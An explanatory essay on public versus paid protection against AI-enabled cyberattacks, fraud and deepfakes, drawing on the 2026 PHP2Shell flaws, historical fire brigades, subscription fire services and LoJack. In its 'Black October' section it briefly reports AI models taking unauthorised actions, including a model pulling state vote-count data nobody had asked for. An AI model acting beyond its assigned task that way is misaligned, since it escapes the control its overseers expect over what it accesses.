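# Public or paid protection against harm caused by AI

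## What protection against AI harm consists of, and who sells it

Protection against AI-enabled harm means services that stop or limit break-ins to computer systems, fraud, and faked voices, images and video, all of which artificial intelligence has made cheaper to carry out. Companies sell most of these services, while governments, charities and volunteers supply some of them free. A seller can usually turn away anyone who does not pay, and some sellers admit only customers they have chosen. This leaves open who should provide protection and what happens to people and organisations that go without it.

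Suppose a large bank and a small rural water utility run their websites on the same software. An attacker who knows of a flaw in that software can try it on both sites in the same minute, at almost no extra cost. The bank employs people to watch its network at night, pays a firm to filter hostile traffic, and may have learned of the flaw from a supplier before the public did. The utility has one technician, who also reads the meters. Attackers do hit small utilities. In October 2026 an intrusion disrupted billing and telephones at an electric cooperative in Colorado (Topping 2026, *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado*), and the criminal group INC Ransom claimed to have stolen data and threatened further disruption.

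### The three services

Cyber defence consists of fixing vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use, and detecting intrusions. To fix a vulnerability, a researcher finds a way to make a program misbehave, works out whether an attacker could use it to take control of the machine, and reports it to the program's maintainers. They write a software update, or patch, which everyone who runs the program then has to install. To detect intrusions, software records logins, running programs and network connections, and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. Businesses, hospitals and governments buy these services from security firms such as Wiz and Sophos and from internet infrastructure companies such as Cloudflare. AI developers have recently started selling them too. When an organisation lacks these defences, it suffers, and so do the people whose records it holds, who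 had no say in its security budget.

Fraud detection software assigns risk scores to payments, calls and messages. Suppose a customer logs in from a new phone and ten minutes later sends $4,000 to an account the customer has never paid. The software gives that payment a high score, and if the score is above a set threshold, the bank holds the payment or calls the customer. A lower threshold stops more fraud but also more honest payments. The main buyers are banks, card companies and telephone companies, and the main sellers are specialist software firms and card networks. Individuals can also subscribe to call-blocking apps and identity monitoring. If fraud goes undetected, either the account holder or the bank loses the money, depending on what the law requires the bank to refund.

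Deepfake screening tries to judge whether a voice, image or video is synthetic. The detector is normally a machine-learning model trained on real and faked samples. It produces a probability, which someone then has to act on. Call centres, newsrooms, online platforms and employers who interview by video buy screening from specialist start-ups and identity-checking firms. A lack of screening often harms people who are not among its buyers, such as a parent who believes the cloned voice of a child, or a person whose face someone has put into a video.

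The three services depend on each other. A break-in at a clinic gives scammers the names and account details that make a call convincing, and they may use a cloned voice to make it. Even a bank with excellent payment checks is affected by the clinic's bad security.

### Black October and the PHP flaws

In October 2026, companies, government agencies and AI developers disclosed a run of incidents that cybersecurity experts named "Black October". According to Lake (2026), in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, some hackers used AI tools to attack at machine speed, some incidents came from human error, and in others AI models took actions that nobody had authorised. For instance, an Anthropic model working on an internal statistics project pulled aggregate vote counts from a Georgia state data site without anyone asking it to. Digitally Literate's *Attack or Outage?*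 (2026) reports that attackers also raised the temperature of freezers in hundreds of French supermarkets to 122°F (50°C).

In the incident most relevant to who gets protected, researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind WordPress, Drupal and the software that runs Wikipedia. The flaws are now known together as PHP2Shell, and the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains both. In the first, if a visitor's request hit its memory limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished internal data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to corrupt memory and run commands on the server. On one common configuration, the attacker could do so without logging in, before any of the website's own code ran. In the second, a fatal error left PHP pointing at memory that belonged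 to an earlier visitor's request.

*PHP2Shell* (Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues, 2026), the account by the Wiz researchers who found both flaws independently, puts the exposure at "70% of the Internet" in its headline. That figure is based on PHP's share of the websites whose server-side language the survey firm W3Techs could identify, which is 69.3% according to EconoTimes' *PHP's Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). This is narrower than the headline suggests, but still an enormous number of websites.

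AI's part in the discovery is easier to establish than in most of the month's stories, because people had examined the flaw before AI was used on it. A PHP developer saw the first signs of the memory problem in 2024. The security team theorised that someone might exploit it, but found no concrete way to do so and turned to other problems. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began an audit of PHP, and on 11 August one of its researchers reported a working attack with the same root cause. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says Calif had used the model GPT-5.6 Sol. The Wiz researchers write that frontier models let them adapt working attacks to several different applications in hours. Wiz sells security, which is a reason for some skepticism about its claim that these are arguably among the worst flaws in software history. The Foundation's account of 2024 supports the more important claim, that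 an attack skilled people had thought impractical became practical.

Calif took twelve days to find and report the attack, and PHP took another 71 to release a patch, on 21 October. Memory management is involved in nearly every request PHP handles, and each candidate repair risked breaking existing websites, opening new ways to crash a server, or forcing changes on a large number of third-party extensions. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a repair, so work stalled and restarted for months before August. The Foundation called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed both the team's decision process and its lack of resources. AI also added to the team's workload. Since 1 July the team had published 15 vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 other reports that proved invalid, duplicate or impossible to reproduce, with a person making every decision. Junfeng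 Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI has made old flaws easier to find and exploit, while defence has not sped up. Yang thinks this could be temporary, if AI becomes able to install patches without interrupting a running site.

The Foundation had planned to release the patch on 22 October, but the flaws' identification numbers began circulating online on the 20th, so the project released it a day early. The first attempts to exploit the flaws dated from 17 October, as Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, and mass activity began shortly after the patch came out.

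Attempts are a poor measure of damage, though, and several early reports confused the two. By 22 October the infrastructure company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had yet worked, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. Japan's banks went offline anyway. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that there was still no publicly known break-in on 26 October, and that the security firm Palo Alto Networks had retracted its statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a tally from servers that the company sets out as bait, recorded 209,276 attempts and two successes by 28 October, with both successes coming from the same address. Even so, a difficult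 attack in skilled hands can seriously harm a few targets long before it becomes widespread. Also on 28 October, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported 24 compromised firewalls and a breach that the article's headline and evidence tie to hackers linked to China.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaws to its list of vulnerabilities under active attack on 26 October and gave civilian federal agencies until 29 October to fix their systems. The order did not apply to the bank or the water utility. The bank would already have had people working on the problem.

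### Attacks, outages and botched fixes

By November the public had begun to see outages as attacks. Lichtenberg's *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’* (2026) reports that four major US systems broke within six days and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the country was "not under systemic attack". The evidence so far supports Rubio's statement. Dataminr's *Understanding Recent Outages and Evaluating Proper Responses* (2026) attributes the failures to strained systems and maintenance problems, and Digitally Literate also concludes that attacks probably did not cause most of that week's grounded flights and bank outages.

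Anyone buying protection needs to distinguish attacks from other causes of downtime. An intrusion detector does nothing for a bank whose own maintenance has taken it offline, and counting such a failure as an attack overstates the need for security spending. Some sites also go offline by choice. According to Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, many sites that had not been attacked shut down as a precaution before the PHP patch.

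Protection can also fail because a fix is incomplete. Tzadik and colleagues wrote in October that the PHP patch fixed the underlying problem and eliminated every variant. On 19 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that PHP had released seven more critical patches, one of which corrected an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. Administrators who had updated in October had to update again, and small organisations that had paid a contractor to do the work may well have had to pay twice.

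### Public goods, club goods and spillovers

Economists sort services of this kind by two properties. The first is whether the service is excludable, meaning that a supplier can withhold it from people who do not pay or are not admitted. The second is whether one person's use leaves less for everyone else.

A public good is something that nobody can keep others from using and that one person's use does not diminish. Paul Samuelson gave the idea its modern form in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954), which concentrates on the second property; later economists made exclusion part of the standard definition. Samuelson's main result concerns how much of such a good a society should produce. With an ordinary good, each buyer compares the price with what the good is worth to that buyer. With a public good everyone consumes the same unit, so the values have to be added together:

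MRS₁ + MRS₂ + … + MRSₙ = MRT

Each MRS (marginal rate of substitution) is what one person would give up for a little more of the good, and MRT (marginal rate of transformation) is what it costs to produce that little more. Suppose a repair to some widely used software costs $500,000 and is worth $1 to each of two million website owners. The repair is worth four times its cost, but no single owner would pay for it. As Samuelson pointed out, each owner also has a reason to understate what the repair is worth to them and let the others pay, so asking for contributions does not reliably fund it.

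PHP fits this description well. The PHP Foundation received $683,550 in donations and investments in 2024 (*Impact and Transparency Report 2024*, 2025), and everyone who uses PHP benefits from its work. A week before the October patch, Daubois (2026), in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*, described the team as a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time and asked for money from businesses that depend on PHP.

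A club good is something that many people can use at once but that a supplier can withhold from those who don't pay. James Buchanan's *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965) sets out the theory. In a shared swimming pool, each new member lowers the cost to the others, until the pool gets crowded. The club is at its best size when the benefit to the others of adding one more member equals the harm from extra crowding. Software complicates this because copies do not crowd each other. A firm that sells a detection program to a thousand customers could serve one more at almost no extra cost, so excluding someone who cannot afford the program saves almost no resources, though the price does pay for developing it. Services that rely on human analysts, however, get crowded very quickly.

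A spillover, or externality, is a benefit or harm to people who took no part in a purchase. A company that secures its servers also protects the people whose data it holds. Its protection may lead attackers to give up, which helps everyone, or to attack someone else instead.

| Item | Can the supplier withhold it? | Does one user leave less for others? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch sent to all users | No, once it is out | No | Public good |
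| Scan of one firm's code | Yes | Yes, it occupies machines and analysts | Private service, with a spillover if others run the same code |
| Shared list of scam numbers | Yes, while only members see it | No | Club good; a public good if the members publish it |
| Bank's payment check | Yes, it covers the bank's own customers | Hardly | Club good |
| Deepfake detector | Yes, through a login or licence | Hardly | Club good; close to a public good if the maker releases it free |
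| Arrest of a fraudster | No | No | Public good |

Who benefits from several of these protections depends on what their providers decide. The owners of the list of scam numbers can publish it or keep it private. An arrest protects everyone the fraudster would have called next, but police have limited time and choose which complaints to pursue.

A public good doesn't necessarily reach everyone, either. When two flaws in WordPress were disclosed in July 2026, the project turned on forced automatic updates for the affected versions it still supported (Tenable, 2026). PHP's patch, however, had to be installed by an administrator. Many administrators relied on ready-made packages from a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, who said some of them would lack the skills to manage without his packages, according to EconoTimes. PHP 8.1 and older versions received no official fixed release, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell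 Exposure Tracker*.

The PHP case also shows that the same work can be excludable at one stage and open to everyone at the next. Calif's audit came through Patch the Planet, a programme in which OpenAI gives open-source projects access to cyber models that it otherwise restricts. OpenAI could have left PHP out of the programme, but the resulting patch went to every PHP user, including Calif's competitors. If Calif had scanned a bank's private code instead, the scan might have cost as much, but the repair would have helped only the bank and its customers.

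Early notice of the flaw was valuable too, alongside the scan and the patch. OpenAI's plan for handling such discoveries, which drew on the PHP episode, lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). Some early notice is plainly useful, since Akamai, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and others used the weeks before the release to prepare stopgap defences for customers who could not install the patch at once.

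Those customers needed the prepared filters because attackers can also learn from a patch. Anyone can compare the old code with the new to see what changed, and AI models make it faster to turn that information into a working attack. The surge of attempts after PHP's release is consistent with this, but the finders also published technical accounts the same day, so the surge can't be attributed to the patch alone. A bank behind one of the filters could spend a few days testing the update before installing it. A water utility running its own site on PHP 8.1 without a filter had, at best, a limited source-code fix that someone would have had to compile.

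## Fire brigades and the household that has not paid

Companies and towns have sold protection against fire since the 1680s, and their history shows what can happen when someone who has not paid has a fire. In a subscription fire service, each household pays a yearly fee. The fees cover buying an engine, training a crew and keeping both ready, which costs nearly as much in a year with few fires as in a year with many. When a subscriber's house catches fire, the crew comes for little or no extra charge.

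A subscription fire brigade faces a dilemma when a house burns and its owner has not paid. The fee was due months earlier, when a fire seemed unlikely, and the owner skipped it or forgot. The brigade already has an engine and sending it costs little, while the house may be everything the family owns, so refusing help is wasteful as well as cruel. But if the crew always comes, other households notice, and fewer of them pay the next year. The fire may also spread to a subscriber next door, whom the crew has promised to protect, so the crew may have to drive out anyway and choose which house to spray.

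### London's insurance brigades

London's first fire insurance company, the Fire Office, opened in 1680, fourteen years after the Great Fire. By 1690 insurers covered one London house in ten, according to the London Museum's *How the Great Fire of London created insurance*. The insurers soon realised that putting out fires could be cheaper than paying to rebuild, so they hired crews, many of them Thames boatmen, and fixed a metal plate called a fire mark to each insured building.

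Evidence from the early years is against the popular story that insurance companies' fire crews let a house burn if it didn't carry their own company's plate. Sillitoe (2022) checked the story period by period in *Did Insurance Fire Brigades let uninsured buildings burn?* Daniel Defoe wrote in the 1690s that the firemen worked hard "whether in houses insured or not insured". The Union Fire Office ordered its men in 1715 to go to all alarms of fire, and other companies gave similar orders in 1717 and 1752. The London Museum's *Fire mark* says there is no record of crews leaving a house to burn because a rival had insured it.

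The story that insurers' firemen refused to help buildings their own office did not insure is mostly wrong about company policy in London, but it may be right about some crews at some fires. In 1840 the *Penny Magazine* recalled that firemen in earlier times had too often refused to make an effort for such buildings. Sillitoe suspects that the legend began in the first half of the eighteenth century, when crews raced each other for cash rewards and then competed for too little water. Orders to attend every fire are weaker evidence than reports of what crews did when they arrived. Outside London, the County Fire Office, an insurer, told its brigades in provincial towns in 1833 not to send engines to uninsured property unless someone promised to cover the expenses.

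Insurers had good commercial reasons to fight uninsured fires. A fire in an uninsured house threatened the insured house beside it, and stopping it at the first house cost the insurer least. The engines also served as advertisements, and a company would have gained little publicity from men who stood and watched. Sillitoe lists charity towards people who could not afford a policy as another motive. From 1707–8 the law also provided a reward of thirty shillings for the first engine to reach a London fire, twenty for the second and ten for the third. Companies also paid each other for help. In 1707 the Hand in Hand office paid 23 men from two rivals for their work at a single fire.

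Running separate brigades was expensive, and on 1 January 1833 ten insurance companies merged theirs into the London Fire Engine Establishment. When the Houses of Parliament burned the following year, the insurers told the government that they had fought the fire as a favour, because nobody had insured the buildings. They said that if they ever had to choose between an insured building and an uninsured one, they would have to let the uninsured one burn, but the government took no action.

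A fire at Cotton's Wharf on Tooley Street in June 1861 changed matters. It killed the brigade's chief, James Braidwood, and took two weeks to extinguish, according to the London Fire Brigade's *Metropolitan Fire Brigade*. A month later Thomson Hankey, a member of Parliament, put the insurers' loss at £1 million, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, *HC Deb 23 July 1861 vol 164 cc1397-402*). The insurers collected only £350,000 a year in premiums on London property, so the fire had cost them almost three years of that income. Hankey also thought it unfair that policyholders were paying to protect people without insurance, since the insurers recovered the brigade's annual cost of £25,000 through premiums. In 1862 the insurers gave notice that they intended to give up the brigade.

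Contrary to the legend, the brigade helped at fires whether or not the owner had insurance, as T. G. Baring, the minister in charge of the eventual bill, explained in Hansard's *Bill 153 Second Reading*. But the insurers put their stations where insured property was most concentrated, and the brigade's managers admitted that they could not protect the whole city. Another member said that Belgravia and Tyburnia, residential districts in the west, had no adequate protection. A crew would come to a house there, but from further away. The uninsured lost out because the insurers' interests could determine who got quick help, even if no crew ever refused anyone.

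A 1774 law required each London parish to keep a fire engine as a public alternative, but most parishes did not fully comply, and many of the engines were no larger than garden engines.

The UK Parliament's *Metropolitan Fire Brigade Act 1865* gave the duty of fighting fires to the Metropolitan Board of Works, a public body, from 1 January 1866. Ministers planned to spend £50,000 a year and divided the bill among three payers:

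- Parishes paid a local property rate of up to a halfpenny in the pound.
- The Treasury paid up to £10,000, because the government owned so much property in London.
- Insurers paid £35 for every £1 million of London property they covered.

The levy of £35 per million pounds of insured property cut the insurers' spending on fire protection. Members of Parliament put the value of London property at about £900 million, of which no more than a third was insured. On £300 million, the levy would come to £10,500, compared with the £25,000 the companies had been spending. Harvey Lewis, a London member, moved to raise it to £87 10s per million, which would have kept their bill at about £25,000. Sir Minto Farquhar replied that the companies had no obligation to provide a brigade and might withdraw or raise premiums. The amendment lost by 61 votes to 16 (*HC Deb 20 June 1865 vol 180 cc529-34*), and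 the insurers' freedom to withdraw had helped them keep the lower rate.

Acton Ayrton, another London member, wanted the owner or occupier of a burning building to pay something towards the brigade, as Manchester required. Baring objected that the charge would come when people could least afford it, and that they would hide fires and try to put them out themselves. Ayrton answered that a man foolish enough to let his house burn rather than call the brigade should be free to do so. But the neighbours' houses might burn too. The Commons rejected Ayrton's clause, although the Act let the brigade charge for fires it fought outside London.

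### South Fulton, Tennessee

The same problem reappeared in rural Obion County, in north-west Tennessee, which had no fire department of its own. Eight of its towns had departments, and South Fulton's served homes outside the city limits only if the owners paid a yearly fee, which was $75 by 2010. Nau (2013), in *Pay for Spray Fire Protection Policy*, says the policy ran for almost twenty years without attracting much notice.

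On 29 September 2010 Gene Cranick's grandson was burning trash near the family's home outside the city when the fire got out of control. The family called 911 and learned that they were not on the list of subscribers. Cranick said he had forgotten to pay. The family lost three dogs, a cat and all their possessions, according to MSNBC's *Firefighters let house burn* (2010). Firefighters protected a neighbouring house, whose owner had paid, when the fire threatened to spread to it. Paulette Cranick told a television station that two years before the fire, the department had responded to one at the house of the Cranicks' son, who had not paid either (reported in Hatton, *Authorities Stand By Decision to Allow House to Burn*, 2010).

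In December 2011, firefighters again let a home burn because its owners had not paid. Vicky Bell watched from her mother's trailer as her own mobile home burned and fire trucks waited at a distance. CBS News' *Firefighters watch home burn; Owners didn't pay* reports that Bell could not get home insurance and that she doubted firefighters could have saved her home. Under the city's rule, crews would still help anyone in physical danger, subscriber or not.

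Mayor David Crocker defended the policy by arguing that people would have no incentive to subscribe if they could pay after a fire started. Insurers likewise would not sell a policy on a house already on fire. South Fulton's taxpayers, who did not include the Cranicks, had also paid for the engines. Kelly Edmison, the fire chief of nearby Union City, argued that a chief who broke the rule would have lost the job, leaving nobody to protect the rural residents who did pay.

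Some evidence suggests that people behave as Crocker feared. In places with subscription fire services, fewer than 70% of people pay, and sometimes as few as 40% do in a scheme's early years, according to Time's *Tennessee County Expands Its Pay Firefighting Policy* (2010). The nearby town of Rives answered every call and billed homeowners $500 afterwards, but half didn't pay. The county government took advantage of free help too. Its commissioners approved a countywide fire plan that Richard Chestean drew up in 1987, but would not raise taxes to fund it. "They never paid because the firefighters came out anyway," Chestean said, as quoted by Nau. James Buchanan, the economist behind the theory of clubs, had described the general problem in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975), where he argued that people have less reason to prepare when they expect someone to help them.

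Still, Crocker's argument shows only that someone who pays on the day of the fire should pay more than someone who paid in advance, not that they should lose the house. South Fulton had good reason to refuse $75 from a neighbour or relative at the scene, but much less reason to refuse $10,000.

### What a fair charge on the day would be

Suppose a household has a 1 in 500 chance of a fire in any given year. If non-subscribers pay a charge C when the crew comes, going without a subscription costs the household C/500 a year on average. This equals the $75 fee when

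C / 500 = $75, so C = $37,500.

The department's accounts lead to the same figure. A thousand such households paying $75 each would bring in $75,000 a year and have about two fires. If none of them subscribed, the department would have to collect $37,500 per fire to raise the same amount.

South Fulton chose a much lower figure when it changed its policy. In March 2012 its commissioners voted three to two to answer every call within five miles of the city and charge non-subscribers $3,500, according to WKMS's *South Fulton Adopts New Fire Subscription Service* (2012). For the household above, that is an average cost of $7 a year, compared with $75 for a subscription. Subscribing saves money only if the chance of fire in a given year is above 1 in 47. *Fire response policy in South Fulton sparks new ordinance* (Menees, 2012) describes a draft under which subscribers also owed $750 per call,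 which raises the threshold to 1 in 37. Blount County, also in Tennessee, charged subscribers $110 a year and everyone else $2,200 for the first two hours, so the threshold there was 1 in 20 for a short fire.

This arithmetic understates the appeal of subscribing, because most people would rather pay a small certain sum than risk a large one, and some pay because they think they should. A charge well below $37,500 could therefore keep many subscribers. Data would be needed to tell how many, and Nau's brief is inconsistent on this point. It calls Blount's pricing extremely successful but also warns that guaranteed help would remove any incentive to pay the fee.

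Collecting $37,500 would be very difficult. The median household in Obion County earned $39,543 a year, and a family that has just had a fire has other bills. Owners without a mortgage don't have to carry insurance, so there may be no insurer to bill. The city can place a lien on the property, which entitles it to payment from an eventual sale, but Crocker predicted that the city would end up owning pieces of land in the county. If only half of households paid, as in Rives, the charge would have to double to $75,000 to raise the same amount, and presumably even fewer would pay that. Baring's objection from 1865 also applies, because someone facing a bill of that size has a strong reason to try to put out the fire themselves before calling the fire department.

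A compulsory fee avoids most of these difficulties. Everyone pays a small amount before anyone has a fire, so the crew doesn't need to check a list. Edmison thought that if every household paid, the $75 fee could fall to $55 or $60. In parts of rural Alabama, fire departments collect about $5 a month through utility bills. Nau recommends a property tax, which also spares fire departments from chasing payments. But a compulsory fee takes away the choice of people who would rather accept the risk, and opposition from voters can block it. South Fulton's fire chief told Nau that county commissioners had once dropped a fire tax because farmers threatened to vote them out, even though the tax would not have applied to farm property.

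Obion County again decided against a tax in 2012. The year before, it had begun collecting subscriptions for most of its towns, but its clerk stopped because of concerns about liability, and the county handed the job back to the towns, WBBJ's *Obion County Makes Changes for Fire Coverage* reports. South Fulton still sells subscriptions. Under a 2024 resolution, reproduced in The Current's *Special Called Meeting, City of South Fulton Commission, July 1* (2024), subscribers pay $100 a year and get their first response free. Households that don't subscribe now get help too, but they are charged $5,000 per response, which many of them would struggle to pay.

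### Private crews in California's wildfires

California differs because residents already have a public fire service, and some buy extra protection against wildfires. Insurers pay for many of the private crews that protect particular homes. AIG began offering this service to wealthy customers in 2005, and Chubb and others followed, often through contractors such as Wildfire Defense Systems of Montana. These crews do much of their work before the flames arrive and after they pass. They clear brush, cover vents to keep embers out, spray retardant and put out smouldering spots. Other private crews work for government agencies and protect the general public.

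A few property owners hire fire crews directly. During the Palisades fire in Los Angeles in January 2025, the developer Rick Caruso had private firefighters at Palisades Village, a shopping centre that survived while much of the neighbourhood burned. According to press reports at the time, a two-person crew with a small vehicle cost about $3,000 a day, and twenty firefighters with four engines cost about $10,000 a day.

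People objected to these crews partly because hydrants on the higher streets had run dry. The city's water department said that demand had reached four times its normal level for fifteen hours, draining three tanks that held about a million gallons each. Caruso's crew brought water tankers, and insurers' crews commonly carry their own water, but a public hydrant is often the easiest place to fill a tanker. Private crews probably used little water, since a 3,000-gallon tanker holds 0.1% of what those three tanks held, so they are unlikely to have caused the shortage. However, a truck filling at a hydrant with falling pressure could take water that a public crew on the same street needed. In 2025 Isaac Bryan, a member of the state assembly, introduced a bill to restrict private crews' use of public water.

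Neighbours can gain from a private crew, because a house that doesn't catch fire doesn't throw embers at the next one. In the 2018 Woolsey fire, private firefighters defended Kim Kardashian and Kanye West's home at the edge of a neighbourhood, and many people credited the crew with saving the houses behind it. That is hard to establish from one street, because the wind and the public crews also mattered. There is better evidence on fire-resistant buildings. *Mandated vs. Voluntary Adaptation to Natural Disasters* (Patrick Baylis and Judson Boomhower, 2021) compared California homes with the same exposure to wildfire and found that those built in 2008 or later were about 40% less likely to burn down than those built in 1990, and that the protection extended to neighbouring houses. Palisades Village opened in 2018, so its construction may deserve some of the credit given to its crew.

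### Emergency help after a cyberattack

Help after a cyberattack has the same problem with timing. Many companies pay a yearly retainer to an incident-response firm, which finds intruders, shuts off their access and restores damaged systems. A company without a retainer has to find help on the day, and usually has to pay more and wait behind the firm's existing clients. The water utility with one technician would probably be in this position. It could not afford a charge high enough to replace the income from everyone's retainers, just as a family in Obion County could not find $37,500 after a fire. But if responders always came free, other utilities would have less reason to budget for security. Baring's worry about concealment is even more relevant here, since a company can hide a break-in much more easily than a householder can hide a fire.

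Capacity limits cyber responders more than it limited the South Fulton fire crew, which was already at the scene and could have put water on the Cranicks' house with little extra effort. A flaw like PHP2Shell exposes organisations worldwide in the same week, so a responder who helps one that hasn't paid may have to keep a paying client waiting. This is much closer to the choice London's insurers described in 1834.

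Responders also have less commercial reason to help non-clients than London's fire insurers had. Those insurers fought fires in uninsured houses because the fire might spread to a neighbouring house that they insured. Computer break-ins spread through shared passwords, suppliers and software, so a hacked utility in the next town may threaten a responder's clients much less than a hacked payroll company on another continent.

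Finally, an attacker, unlike a fire, can look for the organisation with the weakest defences. The Cranicks' unpaid fee did not attract the fire, and their neighbours' subscriptions did not divert it towards them.

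## Whether private security deters attacks or moves them to others

A burglar who sees bars on a window may go home or try the house next door. If the burglar goes home, the bars have deterred a crime, and the neighbours are safer without having spent anything. If the burglar goes next door, the bars have only diverted the crime, and the purchase has left the neighbour worse off. A government would want to subsidise protection that deters attacks, but it has little reason to encourage protection that only diverts them.

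*Private security and the public safety* (Clotfelter, 1978) pointed out that one potential victim's reasons for preventing crime can differ from those of potential victims as a group. *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991) built a more detailed model in which the result depends on whether a thief can see a precaution before choosing a target. For example, a thief can see bars from the street and avoid that house, but can't avoid houses with safes because the safes aren't visible from outside.

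### A thousand targets and a hundred attacks

Suppose 1,000 identical targets face 100 attacks a year, and each attack succeeds and costs the victim $10,000. Each target's annual risk is 10%, and total annual losses are $1 million. Half of the targets then buy protection that always works.

If attackers can see which 500 targets have bought protection, they attack only the other 500. Every attack still succeeds, so attackers have no reason to make fewer than 100. The risk to each unprotected target doubles from 10% to 20%, and total losses stay at $1 million.

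If attackers can't see the protection, half of their attacks hit protected targets and fail. Attacking now pays half as well, so some attackers give up. Suppose attacks drop to 60, spread evenly across protected and unprotected targets. Everyone's risk of an attack is then 6%. Only 30 succeed, and losses fall to $300,000.

These two cases differ in both visibility and the number of attacks. The table separates the two.

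| Protection of half the targets | Attacks | Risk of attack if unprotected | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| Visible, attacks unchanged | 100 | 20% | 100 |
| Visible, attacks fall to 60 | 60 | 12% | 60 |
| Hidden, attacks unchanged | 100 | 10% | 50 |
| Hidden, attacks fall to 60 | 60 | 6% | 30 |

Hidden protection halves the losses even if nobody gives up attacking, because attackers waste half their attempts on protected targets. But this saves money only for the buyers. Those without protection gain only if the number of attacks falls and, when protection is visible, only if it falls by more than half, to below 50.

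The example also shows why a market can sell too much of one kind of protection and too little of the other. Suppose protection costs $900 a year. Visible protection is worth $1,000 to the first buyer, who had a 10% chance of losing $10,000. Once half the targets have bought it, they are spending $450,000 a year in total, but attackers take as much as before because they have moved to the other half. Those targets now face a 20% risk, so visible protection is worth $2,000 to each of them, and sales grow. Diversion ends when attackers run out of unprotected targets, but buyers can spend a lot before then.

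Hidden protection becomes less attractive as more people buy it. When half the targets have it and attacks have fallen to 60, the next buyer would save only $600 a year on average, so they won't pay $900 for it. Sales would therefore stop before half the targets are covered, even though covering half costs $450,000 and prevents $700,000 of losses.

### What each buyer leaves out

In Shavell's model, a household spends x on precautions. The chance that a thief enters is p, and a thief who enters takes s(x), which falls as x rises. The household wants to minimise its expected loss plus its spending, p·s(x) + x. With a hidden precaution it can't affect p, so it stops spending when

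−p·s′(x) = 1,

which means that one more dollar of precautions would save exactly one dollar of expected theft. With a visible precaution, the household's spending also sends thieves elsewhere, so it spends more.

If all households chose x together, no house would be an easier target than the next, and there would be no diversion. However, theft would become less rewarding everywhere, thieves would do less of it, and p would fall. The households would stop spending when

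−p′(x)·s(x) − p·s′(x) = 1.

A household deciding alone ignores deterrence, since one more safe has almost no effect on how much thieves steal. Households therefore buy fewer hidden precautions than they would if they decided together. Visible precautions also divert thieves to other households, so households may buy too many of them if diversion is stronger than deterrence, or too few if deterrence is stronger.

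Shavell doesn't count stolen goods as a loss to society, because the thief gains what the victim loses. The social costs in the model are spending on precautions and the effort that thieves put into stealing. This is a poor fit for cyberattacks, because an intruder who shuts down a utility's billing system gains little from the disruption itself. Clotfelter counts victims' losses as a social cost, which makes more sense here, and the example above does the same.

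Owners of hidden protection also have a reason to reveal it. In Shavell's example, a car owner puts a sticker on the window saying the car has an alarm. The sticker diverts thieves to other cars, at least until people without alarms get the same sticker.

Both the example and the model assume identical targets. But *“Eggshell” Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* argues that people whom crime would hurt most tend to take more precautions, so diversion can move crime to victims who suffer less from it. For example, an attack diverted from a hospital to a furniture shop would probably do less harm. However, spending on security also depends on what an organisation can afford, and a rural water utility may have a small budget and a lot to lose.

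### LoJack, the hidden car tracker

LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Thieves can't tell from the outside whether a car has one, so it doesn't deter them from taking that particular car. Any fall it causes in the overall theft rate therefore also benefits owners who didn't buy it.

Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that car theft fell sharply where LoJack became available. They estimated that each additional tracker had historically brought social benefits of about fifteen times its cost. According to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), every three trackers in a central city prevented one theft a year. Buyers and their insurers together received less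 than 10% of the total benefit. Even a tenth of the benefit would be one and a half times the tracker's cost, which helps explain why anyone bought LoJack. But insured owners got little of that share, because insurers bear most of the cost of a theft and offered discounts too small to make up the difference.

It may seem strange that so few trackers could have such a large effect. After five years in a city, only about 2% of cars had one, according to *Lojack*, a set of lecture slides on the study. The slides explain the effect through "chop shops", which take stolen cars apart and sell the pieces. If 3% of cars carry trackers and a shop handles 50 stolen cars a year, the chance that at least one of them has a tracker is

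1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 78%.

A shop that handles 100 stolen cars has a 95% chance of receiving at least one with a tracker. One tracker can lead the police to the whole business, and in Los Angeles police used LoJack trackers to break up 53 such shops.

The comparison covered 57 large American cities from 1981 to 1994, a period when crime rates were changing quickly. LoJack also entered cities with unusually high rates of car theft, averaging 1.8 thefts a year per 100 residents, compared with 1.2 in the full sample. If theft in those cities would have fallen anyway, the estimates overstate LoJack's effect. But other crimes changed little when LoJack arrived, which is evidence against a general fall in crime in those cities.

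### When thieves knew which cars had it

In Mexico, thieves could tell from a car's model, such as the Ford Windstar, that it was likely to carry LoJack, even though the transmitter was hidden. From 2001 Ford installed LoJack free in certain new models, eventually nine, in four states, and dealers ran publicity campaigns naming the models.

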